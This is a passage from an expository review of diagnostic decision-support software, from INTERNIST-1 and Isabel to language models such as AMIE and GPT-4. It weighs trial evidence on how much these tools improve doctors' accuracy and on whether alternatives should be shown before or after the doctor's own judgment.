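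Miller and colleagues acknowledge this method's faults. A patient with too much bilirubin in the blood usually has it in the urine as well, but a disease that explains both gets points for each, which favors common explanations. The program also couldn't reverse a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it, so it was subject to its own kind of premature closure.

Researchers tested the diagnostic program INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which contained 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the patients' own doctors got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal got 35. This was a respectable result for a program that used simple arithmetic, though the researchers had left out 23 other cases because it had no profile for at least one of the diseases.

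Miller (2010) reports in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a full analysis with INTERNIST-1 took the user 60 to 90 minutes. Miller came to reject the model he called the "Greek Oracle", in which a doctor hands over a case and waits for the answer, because few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. He and his colleagues put INTERNIST-1's disease profiles into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for personal computers that answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor who entered fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count got a list of 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart's lining ranked first. The doctor could also enter their own diagnosis and see which findings it explained and which expected findings were missing.

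Other programs of the period differed mainly in how they ranked diseases and what they accepted as input. *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management* describes how Iliad applied Bayes' rule, starting from how common each disease was. Iliad's ranking was therefore only a rough guide, because how common a disease is can vary by region.

DXplain also turns a set of findings into a ranked list of possible diagnoses, but the findings have to match terms it recognizes. In *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support*, six practitioners entered the same findings into DXplain and its rival Isabel, using each program's auto-complete, and noted which terms had no match.

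Isabel began as a program for children's doctors and works somewhat like a search engine. In the version tested in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues, 2006), the doctor types the patient's findings in ordinary words. The program converts medical slang into standard terms, compares the findings with written descriptions of more than 5,000 diseases, and shows ten suggestions, which are not ranked by probability. Its designers meant it to remind doctors of diagnoses they might have missed.

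### How a language model makes its list

A language model has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow which. When someone gives it a case and asks for likely diagnoses, it writes a list that fits the preceding text, without using a table of diseases or adding up points.

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had trained further on medical questions, medical conversations and summaries of patient records. They gave the model the case and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line. The ranking was the order in which the model wrote them, so a diagnosis's place on the list can't be traced to points for particular findings, such as 10 points for spider nevi.

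In return, the doctor doesn't have to translate the patient's story into the program's vocabulary. The model in this study took in whole histories of about 1,000 words and could answer follow-up questions. But in a pilot study, doctors who asked about laboratory values that weren't in the case could get invented answers, so the researchers warned later participants not to ask for such values.

### How often the list contains the right diagnosis

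*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 36 articles on the older programs. The programs' lists included the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, pooled across the studies that reported this.

| Program | Share of lists with the right diagnosis | 95% confidence interval | Variation between studies beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
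| Isabel | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 82% |
| DXplain | 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.79 | 68% |
| QMR | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 87% |
| Iliad | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.86 | 99% |
| All programs | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 97% |

The last column shows I², the estimated share of the variation between studies that comes from real differences rather than chance. Here it is close to 100%. The studies used different patients, different users and cases of different difficulty, and their results ranged from 25% to 98%, so the averages don't predict how often a program would succeed in a particular hospital.

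Isabel and DXplain were mostly tested on different cases, so the table also doesn't show that Isabel is better. When Bond and colleagues (2011) gave four programs the same 20 cases, Isabel and DXplain tied for first place.

The measure also rewards long lists, since a program that listed every known disease would score 100% without being useful. QMR averaged 48.5 diagnoses per case in one study, while Isabel averaged 13 in one study and 30 in another. Only two studies reported how often the right diagnosis came first: 23% and 28%. Riches and colleagues also note that some of the studies received funding from the software's manufacturers, and that only 3 of the 36 used a program in real time.

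A more recent test shows that the software's results depend heavily on the input. *Cracking the code* (Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 patients in Bonn who had gone at least six months without a diagnosis and might have a rare disease. The patients answered a questionnaire about their symptoms, history, drugs and test results. A conference of specialists discussed each case, and the researchers later entered the same information into Isabel without first selecting the relevant details.

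For 66 of the patients, none of Isabel's top ten suggestions matched any diagnosis the specialists had proposed. This is much worse than 0.89 would suggest, but the two figures measure different things. Privacy rules kept the researchers from learning the patients' actual diagnoses, so they could only compare Isabel's suggestions with the specialists' suspected diagnoses, some of which may have been wrong. Sendtner and colleagues think the program did badly because nobody had filtered the information. In many of the earlier studies, a clinician had already chosen which findings to enter, and choosing them is a large part of making a diagnosis.

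### How much users improve

Riches and colleagues found five studies in which people diagnosed cases, consulted a program, and then could change their answers. Accuracy improved by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21). The improvement is statistically significant and, unlike the figures for the lists, consistent across studies, but it is small, and they doubt that it matters much in practice.

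The largest of the five was a 1999 experiment by Friedman and colleagues, in which clinicians used QMR or Iliad on difficult cases from real patients. According to Ramnarayan and colleagues, the program prompted the correct diagnosis in about one consultation in 16. Users spent about 8 minutes on a case without the program and another 22 with it.

Consulting a program can also do harm. In Friedman's experiment, users removed a correct diagnosis from their own list after consultation in 6.3% of cases with Iliad and 5.8% with QMR. A doctor who has the right diagnosis may lose confidence in it after seeing thirty others.

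Ramnarayan and colleagues tested Isabel in a similar way but included ordinary cases as well as difficult ones. The 76 participants ranged from medical students to consultants (senior specialists). They read short cases based on children who had come to emergency departments, typed in the findings they considered important, and wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments. Isabel then showed ten suggestions, and the participants could revise their plans without seeing the case again. Two experienced pediatricians had decided which diagnoses a safe plan had to include, about two for each case.

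In 94 of their 751 attempts at a case (12.5%), participants added at least one important diagnosis after seeing Isabel's suggestions. The most likely diagnosis was in 67.5% of their lists before they saw the suggestions and 74.7% after. No one deleted an important diagnosis, and participants spent a median of one minute on the suggestions.

The average list grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7. About 0.7 of the 1.8 added diagnoses were irrelevant, but they led to very few extra irrelevant tests, so the doctors don't seem to have acted on everything they added. Medical students added the most diagnoses, both useful and useless. In 44 of the 751 attempts, participants also dropped an important test they had originally planned, which counting diagnoses doesn't measure.

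The study had no control group that reconsidered its answers without Isabel. Ramnarayan and colleagues note that every important diagnosis people added was on Isabel's list, which makes it likely that the list prompted them but doesn't prove it. A doctor could have thought of meningitis independently and then found it on the screen. The paper also lists the company that sells Isabel as an author affiliation.

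### Where the gain is lost

In an earlier test, one of Isabel's developers entered the key findings from about 200 cases, and the program's suggestions included the final diagnosis in 95% of them. In the experiment with users, the most likely diagnosis was missing from 244 of the users' lists before they consulted Isabel and from 190 afterwards, a reduction of about 22%. The two percentages come from different tests, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but users clearly missed out on a large share of the possible benefit.

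Part of it disappears when doctors never open the program. The effect on a whole practice is roughly

gain = share of cases in which the doctor consults × (share of consultations that add the right diagnosis − share that remove it)

Every doctor in the experiment consulted Isabel, and the gain was 7.2 percentage points. If doctors consulted it in one case out of ten and benefited as much each time, the gain across all their patients would be about 0.7 points.

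Doctors seem to consult such programs rarely. All the clinicians in Ramnarayan's experiment had registered for Isabel before it began, but only 6 of the 76 participants had been using it at least once a week. In another study, described by Riches and colleagues, only 56% of the students assigned to solve a problem with Isabel used it.

Older programs took between 22 minutes and four hours per case, which gave doctors a good reason not to use them. Several studies of Isabel report times between less than a minute and six minutes. But even a fast program, like reflection, helps only doctors who see a reason to use it. Ramnarayan and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underestimate their need for help and that how difficult they find a case doesn't match how well they do on it. In their own study, participants missed important diagnoses slightly more often in easy cases than in hard ones.

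A doctor who does open the program may enter only the findings that fit the first hypothesis, and the program then appears to confirm that hypothesis independently. INTERNIST-1's scoring method shows how this can happen. If the doctor leaves out the lawyer's spider nevi, alcoholic hepatitis loses 10 points. The cancer probably doesn't explain spider nevi, so it also avoids a penalty for leaving them unexplained, which is another 10 points if the import of spider nevi is 3. The one omission has then shifted the difference between the two scores by 20 points in favor of the doctor's first idea.

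It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Ramnarayan and colleagues found that people typed markedly different things about the same case, but this didn't seem to change Isabel's suggestions much. Isabel matches text loosely, which may make it less sensitive to an omission than a program that counts points. If Sendtner and colleagues are right that Isabel did badly on their patients because the information was unfiltered, entering everything isn't a simple remedy. Doctors might select findings more evenly if they used the program before forming a firm opinion.

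Finally, doctors can pass over the right diagnosis even when the software suggests it. In an example from Ramnarayan and colleagues, one participant's plan for a sick child left out meningitis and encephalitis, dangerous infections or inflammations in and around the brain. Isabel suggested both, but he changed nothing. Riches and colleagues found two studies that reported the same problem.

Doctors are more likely to pass over a right suggestion when the list is long, or when it is short but comes without explanations. Isabel gave no reasons for preferring one of its ten suggestions to another, and Ramnarayan and colleagues suspect that this is why some people ignored good advice. Yet doctors still need to use their judgment to reject wrong suggestions, even though they will sometimes reject a right one.

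### Trials of language models

Language models remove some of these obstacles, since they accept ordinary writing and can explain their suggestions. McDuff and colleagues tested whether a model based on PaLM 2 helped doctors diagnose 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of 20 American internists read each case, and each wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet search and other ordinary resources, while the other could also use the model.

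| Who made the list | Right diagnosis in the top ten | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with the model | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| The model alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

The doctors who used the model improved far more than users of the older programs had. But those who used search improved too, so a fair estimate of what the model adds is the difference between the two groups. That difference was about seven percentage points for listing the correct diagnosis in the top ten, and less than one point for ranking it first.

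Their lists also became longer, from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6 with the model, compared with 6.9 with search. Specialists who had read the full cases rated the lists made with the model as more comprehensive and more appropriate, so at least some of the added diagnoses were worth including. Even so, the doctors may have copied some of them from the model.

The doctors would have done better on these cases by handing in the model's list unchanged, even though the model saw only text and they could also see images and tables of laboratory results. Apparently the doctors left out some of its correct suggestions, as Isabel's users had.

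These results warrant caution. The published cases are written as puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to solve them, while a doctor meeting a new patient doesn't have such a neat set of clues. About 17% of the cases overlapped with text the model had been trained on, though its results were similar on recent cases with no overlap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employed all its authors. In 2025 *Nature* published a later version, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which reports the same pattern and names the model AMIE.

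Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, got a more discouraging result with GPT-4, which then powered the paid version of ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases either with ordinary resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, or with those resources plus GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases.

Goh and colleagues asked doctors for something close to structured reflection on three possible diagnoses, then a final choice and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored all of these, not just whether the diagnosis was right.

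The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. The doctors with GPT-4 weren't significantly faster. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%.

The doctors consulted the model in every surviving transcript, so a failure to use it can't explain why they did worse than it did. They may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers, who had refined their prompt over several rounds. Goh and colleagues favor this explanation and suggest training doctors to write prompts or building good prompts into the software. The doctors may also have read good answers and preferred their own. The trial wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

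GPT-4's higher score also doesn't show that it was the better diagnostician. The score rewarded writing down evidence for and against three diagnoses, which a model does completely and without tiring. A doctor with about ten minutes for each case may know that a finding counts against a diagnosis but not write it down. The model's result also rests on only three attempts at each of six cases, and its estimated advantage over doctors who worked without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

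The two trials disagree less than they seem to, because they were set up differently. McDuff's doctors could list up to ten diagnoses, and there was no penalty for adding a wrong one from the model. Goh's doctors could list only three, so they had to leave out another diagnosis to add the model's, and most of their score depended on things other than that list. McDuff's interface also had the case history already loaded and suggested the first question, which protected the doctors from entering a one-sided selection of findings. In both trials, the model alone did better than the doctors who used it.

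### A diagnostic system in a working clinic

In written cases the findings are already collected, but in practice someone has to get them from the patient. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. It ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

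One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before a clinic appointment for a new complaint. AMIE asked about their symptoms, formed and revised hypotheses, and ended by naming possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation over a video call and never had to stop one for safety. The doctor or nurse practitioner seeing the patient was meant to receive the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses, before the appointment.

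Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's suggestions included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and was the first in 55.

This is an impressive result for a system that had only a typed conversation. But in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgment, often that of the clinician who saw the patient and may already have read AMIE's suggestions. If that clinician diagnosed sinusitis because AMIE had suggested it, AMIE would be counted as correct. This could explain why AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the cases without a test, but its accuracy was also high in the others, and complaints that need no test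 may simply be easier to diagnose.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses with the clinicians' own, without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in quality. To hide the source of each list, the researchers had to cut both to the same length, which removed any advantage AMIE had from listing more diagnoses. The physicians rated the clinicians' plans for the patients as more practical and less wasteful than AMIE's.

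The study can't show whether AMIE made the clinicians more accurate, because every patient used it and so there was no comparison group. The clinicians returned 60 surveys about individual visits, and in 16 they said they hadn't had a chance to look at AMIE's material. The researchers had to email it separately from the patient's record, so better software could fix some of this. In 75% of the other 44 surveys, clinicians called the material helpful for preparing, and in 57% they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians said they spent less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking what AMIE had collected. That might leave more time to consider alternatives, or it might mean that AMIE's first ideas now determined what they looked for. Some supervising physicians warned about anchoring for this reason.

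PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 are old models as of December 2026, when OpenAI is on GPT-6.2 and Google is on Gemini 4. Brodeur and colleagues already describe models that reason before answering as far ahead of programs like DXplain and Isabel. The models' scores in these trials are therefore a poor guide to what the best current ones can do alone. It is harder to say how much more a doctor would gain from a newer model. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 scored 92% alone and doctors with access to it scored 76%, so the doctors could have improved a lot before the model's ability limited them.

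## When to show the alternatives

An aid can suggest diagnoses before the doctor has asked the patient anything (early support) or after the doctor has gathered the evidence and reached an answer (late support). Programs like QMR almost had to give late support, because the doctor had to collect the findings before typing them in.

The argument for early support is that doctors ask about the diseases they already have in mind, so a suggestion at the end may come too late to change their questions. Late support, on the other hand, lets doctors think about the case before they see the machine's list. If they read the list first, a bad suggestion can bias how they interpret everything they read afterwards, and nobody can tell later what they would have concluded alone.

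Several groups of researchers have tested the two orders against each other, and their results conflict.

### A list before the first question

The best-known evidence for early support is *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014). In this study, 297 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients over the internet while on the phone to a researcher. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. Each case had one correct diagnosis, but a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had ovarian cancer that could pass for irritable bowel syndrome, and another had a blood clot in the lung that could pass for a chest infection.

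Every GP first read the reason for the visit and some background about the patient, such as age, risk factors and past illnesses. The GP then asked for any further information they wanted, and the researcher put the answers on the screen. A control group did this without help until they gave a diagnosis.

For the other two groups, the researchers had prepared a list for each patient by entering the background and the reason for the visit into DXplain. Two of the researchers, both GPs, checked the results. The lists had 17 diagnoses on average and always included the correct one.

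The early-support group saw the list, in random order, before asking anything. It stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and the GPs had to confirm that they had read it. It then disappeared, but they could bring it back with a button. The late-support group first gave a diagnosis and a plan, then saw only the listed diagnoses that their questions hadn't ruled out. A GP who had asked about chest wall tenderness, for example, didn't see costochondritis, an inflammation of the rib cartilage. After seeing the list, the late-support GPs could ask more questions and change their answers.

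The control group got 63% of the diagnoses right, the early-support group 69% and the late-support group 65%. Early support raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). For late support the factor was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which is compatible with no effect. The researchers found no sign that early support made GPs ask more questions or take longer, or that it helped only with hard cases or only inexperienced doctors.

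A gain of six percentage points is about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, with a confidence interval of 9 to 146 patients. That is respectable for a list of names, but the trial tested the list under conditions that favored it. In practice, a program sometimes leaves out the right disease, and a busy doctor may close the window within seconds.

Even with these advantages, GPs in the early-support group got 31% of the cases wrong after reading a list that contained the right answer, so seeing the right disease named was often not enough for a correct diagnosis. They were clearly not just copying, and a list of 17 diseases in random order gives a doctor little to copy.

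In every case in the trial, including the easy ones, the correct diagnosis was less common than the main alternative. The trial therefore couldn't measure the harm early support might do when the more common diagnosis is right. For example, a GP who sees "ovarian cancer" on the screen might send a patient with irritable bowel syndrome for a scan she doesn't need.

The trial also doesn't establish that early support is better than late support. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each aided group with the control group, and only the early group differed significantly. But the two aided groups were only four points apart, and their confidence intervals overlap. It is also unclear how the early list helped. The GPs didn't search for more information, and *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, which reports later experiments from the same research program, found no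 clear and consistent effect on how doctors reasoned.

### The early list in a consulting room

The next step was to build the list into the software GPs already use. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, did this with a commercial patient record system and tested it with 34 London GPs. Actors played the patients, the room looked like an ordinary consulting room, and the appointments were ten minutes apart.

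As soon as the GP typed in the reason for the visit, a list of 16 to 22 diagnoses appeared, grouped into common, uncommon and rare. The GP didn't have to decide to ask for help, a step that had held back older programs. In one hospital trial of Isabel, junior doctors looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. The list also changed its order as the GP recorded symptoms, so it continued to support the GP after the early stage.

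Each GP saw six patients without the aid and, on a later day, six others with it.

| Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Appropriate plan for the patient | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Certainty about the diagnosis (0 to 10) | 7.61 | 8.01 |
| Tests ordered | 2.51 | 2.83 |
| Length of consultation, minutes | 13.73 | 14.42 |
| Symptoms and signs recorded | 1.64 | 12.35 |

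The differences in tests and time were not significant, and the actors were equally satisfied with both kinds of consultation. The GPs also kept much fuller records with the aid, because they had to enter findings during the visit to update the list. Without it, most wrote their notes at the end, when it is easy to remember mainly what fits the diagnosis.

A weakness of this design is that the GPs always worked without the aid first, so practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers chose this order so that experience with the aid couldn't improve the GPs' unaided performance. They checked for improvement from the first patient to the last within each session and found no significant change. But the estimates suggested some improvement in both sessions, and with so few GPs the researchers could have missed a moderate practice effect. The study also had no group that received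 late support.

The increase in certainty is a little worrying because GPs who used the aid were still wrong in 85 of 204 consultations, and a doctor who is surer of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to reconsider it.

### Isabel before and after the facts

A Canadian trial had a different result. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practicing physicians to use Isabel at one of two points in 16 written cases. The cases were the eight easiest and eight hardest from Friedman's 1999 experiment with QMR and Iliad.

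Everyone began with one line of the case, such as a 32-year-old man with double vision and difficulty swallowing, and wrote a differential diagnosis. The early group then used Isabel, revised the list, read the rest of the case and revised again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised the list before using Isabel and making a final revision. Nobody could use Isabel twice.

| Stage | Early group: diagnoses listed | Early group: lists with the right diagnosis | Late group: diagnoses listed | Late group: lists with the right diagnosis |
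|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list, from one line | 5.64 | 0.12 | 5.05 | 0.11 |
| Second list | 7.96 (after Isabel) | 0.19 | 5.30 (after the full case) | 0.21 |
| Final list | 7.06 (after the full case) | 0.25 | 6.19 (after Isabel) | 0.30 |

Isabel added 2.32 hypotheses when people used it early and 0.89 when they used it late. But the late group's final lists, although shorter, were five percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1 to 8).

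The early group dropped nearly one hypothesis per case after reading the rest of the facts, as people should when they start with a wide list, but what they kept wasn't always the right disease.

The late group wrote its second list after reading the whole case without Isabel, and 0.21 of those lists had the right diagnosis. The figure was 0.25 for people who had read the same facts and used Isabel early. By this comparison, early use added about four points. The gain from late use was larger, at nine points, but it compares the same people before and after, and no group reconsidered its list without Isabel. Some of that gain may come from taking another look.

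Timing alone probably doesn't explain why the Canadian trial's results differed from the British trial's. In the British trial, the early list always contained the right diagnosis. In the Canadian one, participants who used Isabel early could enter little more than "double vision and difficulty swallowing", while those who used it late could draw on the whole case, so the late group may have received better suggestions. Sibbald and colleagues also point out that their participants were adding to a list, while the British GPs had already committed to a single diagnosis and would have had to give it up.

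According to the paper, the researchers expected late use to improve accuracy and early use to produce more hypotheses, and the results fit. But the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis* (2020), predicts that early use would improve accuracy more. The researchers registered the trial after it had ended. The accuracy result is therefore better treated as a surprise that needs explaining than as a successful prediction.

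### A language model as first or second opinion

A language model can give reasons for its suggestions, which might make it harder to ignore at the end of a case and more persuasive at the beginning. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both timings with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six of the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used.

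In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and read its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered on their own with ordinary resources. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the system's analysis, and had to revise their answers or keep them. The system also produced a table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with its own, with a critique of each one. The AI-second group saw this table immediately, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it.

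Doctors scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 85% with the AI opinion first and 82% with it second. GPT-4 alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point gap.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. The improvement from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from doctors reviewing their answers, and they may have tried less hard the first time because they knew help was coming. The 75% and 85% scores come from different people, and Everett and colleagues randomized whole sessions of up to five participants instead of individuals. The baseline is probably not far off, though, since Goh's doctors scored 74% on the same cases without GPT-4.

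The order mattered more for clinically actionable decisions (the final diagnosis and the next steps), where the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups listed evidence for and against each diagnosis equally well.

This is the best evidence for showing a language model's opinion first, but it doesn't show why the doctors did better. They may have considered more possibilities. Or they may have found the model more persuasive because they hadn't yet committed to an answer. Since the model alone outscored them, deferring to it would raise their scores whether or not they checked anything. The model's second opinion was also less independent than it should have been, because the model had seen the doctor's answers and often repeated them.

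In the AI-second group, the score for actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after the doctor read the system's analysis and fell in 12, or 8%. The declines can be counted only because the doctors had already written down an answer. The AI-first group may have abandoned as many good ideas, or more, without recording them, so the 8% doesn't show that asking for the AI's opinion second is worse.

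### What radiologists do with advice they see first

Anchoring on a machine's advice is easier to see in radiology, because the advice is usually a simple mark on an image. Most of these systems make recommendations, so the results apply only partly to a list of alternatives.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's estimates. A red triangle marked every finding for which the AI's estimated likelihood was at least 60%.

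Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with 71% of the marked findings, against 65% for those who had recorded their own view first. The triangle's effect is clearest near the 60% line, because the AI rates findings just above and just below it almost the same. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Those who had recorded their own view first reported 25% and 40%. Some of the increase must reflect real differences between the findings, since it also appears among radiologists who hardly changed anything after seeing the triangles, but it was much larger for those who saw them from the start.

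Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once followed it more when it was wrong than those who first committed to their own answer. On findings that experts seldom dispute, the first group's accuracy was 62% when the AI was wrong, compared with 66% for the second. When the AI was right, the first group did slightly better, at 96% against 94%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% with the AI shown at once and 90% with it shown afterwards, while the AI alone reached 94%. Anchoring was minimal for findings that need immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

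Radiologists who committed to their findings before seeing the AI's were more independent, but the AI's disagreement seldom made them doubt their judgment. They revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. When they reported something the AI hadn't marked, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. These figures are rough because there were only 19 participants.

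Other experiments show how strongly a single wrong answer can sway people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists made-up suggestions about mammograms and said they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

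Experience seems to protect people more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Neither experiment compared early with late advice, so they show why the order might matter but not which order is better.

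People who form a view first sometimes still move toward the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in pathology made a numerical estimate alone, then made it again while seeing an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not this improved their answer, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. These experts may have given way when the veterinary radiologists didn't because adjusting a number is easier than abandoning a diagnosis.

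A human colleague's opinion can anchor people too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, the second reader was more likely to correct it if it came from an AI than if it came from a person. The odds of a correct final decision in those cases were about twice as high. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

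### When a second look works

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides the main evidence against showing AI advice first. In this experiment, physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. Some received AI advice together with the patient's information, some after making an initial diagnosis, and some not at all. Those who received it after their own diagnosis were the most accurate, and their confidence best matched their accuracy. Those without advice did worst on both measures.

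The recordings suggest a reason. Physicians who had to diagnose first processed the patient's information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The British GPs, by contrast, got only a list of possible diagnoses after making their own, with no argument for any of them. Perhaps late support works only when it gives people reasons to weigh against what they already believe.

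Time may also explain some of the conflict. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents of varying reliability and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a language model from the start, others only in the last third of their time, and others not at all.

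Given 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. Given 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped those who began alone but did little for the others. Apparently the model took the place of reading, which helps only people who have no time to read. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they couldn't be relied on to notice the effect. The two conditions resemble a ten-minute appointment and an unhurried review of a difficult case, though the participants weren't diagnosing patients.

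### The value of a recorded first hypothesis

Only showing the alternatives late guarantees a record of what the doctor thought independently. A hospital can use that record to see how often the aid corrects a wrong diagnosis and how often it leads a doctor to abandon a right one. If a doctor starts from the machine's list, no one can tell afterwards which parts of the final diagnosis came from the doctor and which from the machine.

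An independent judgment can also improve the decision itself. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, with one in which the person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, that answer is used, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Judging separately was more accurate than giving people advice in every dataset the researchers examined. They think this is because people aren't good enough at telling right advice from wrong. But the method needs a second person for each disagreement, and it chooses between existing answers without giving anyone a new hypothesis.

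Recording a judgment before seeing the alternatives adds less time than one might expect. In the veterinary study, a median image took 152 seconds when radiologists recorded their findings first and 139 seconds when they didn't, a difference well within random variation. Doctors in the GPT-4 trial took 688 seconds per case when they used the AI second and 631 when they used it first, which was also not a significant difference. Excluding six people who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it significant. Participants in the Isabel trial spent 189 seconds with the program when they used it late and 89 when they used it early, presumably because they had more to enter and compare.

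### The lawyer, in both orders

With early support, the program starts with the record of the lawyer with abdominal pain and his reason for coming: he is 45, the pain is in his upper abdomen, and he has had an ulcer and an operation for prostate cancer. If the program lists fifteen diagnoses in no particular order, including stomach cancer, gallstones and cirrhosis, the doctor asks how much he drinks and then examines him with cirrhosis in mind. The doctor then recognizes his spider nevi as a possible sign of cirrhosis, when they might otherwise have been passed over.

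But the prostate cancer is also in the record, so the list will probably include a return of the cancer too. The program would then draw attention to the detail that misled the students. This may do little harm if it is one item in fifteen, but putting it at the top of a ranked list would emphasize it before the doctor's examination, when it could do the most harm.

With late support, the program suggests alternatives after the doctor has taken the history, examined the lawyer, read the blood tests and written "recurrent prostate cancer". If the doctor noticed and entered the irregular liver and the shrunken testicles, the program can use them and has a much better chance of suggesting cirrhosis. To accept that suggestion, the doctor has to give up the first diagnosis, and may already have ordered a bone scan. If the doctor does change the diagnosis, both answers are on file, and a colleague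 can ask what changed.

If the program wrongly suggests only gallstones, a doctor who has already written "cirrhosis" has another diagnosis to compare with it and some reasons for that diagnosis, while a doctor who started with the program's suggestion may have no alternative in mind.

### Choosing an order

Showing alternatives early suits routine GP appointments. They are short, the main danger is that the doctor never thinks of the disease, and a doctor who feels no need for help won't ask for it. The list should be broad and unranked, because most of the evidence that early advice misleads people comes from aids that gave a single answer.

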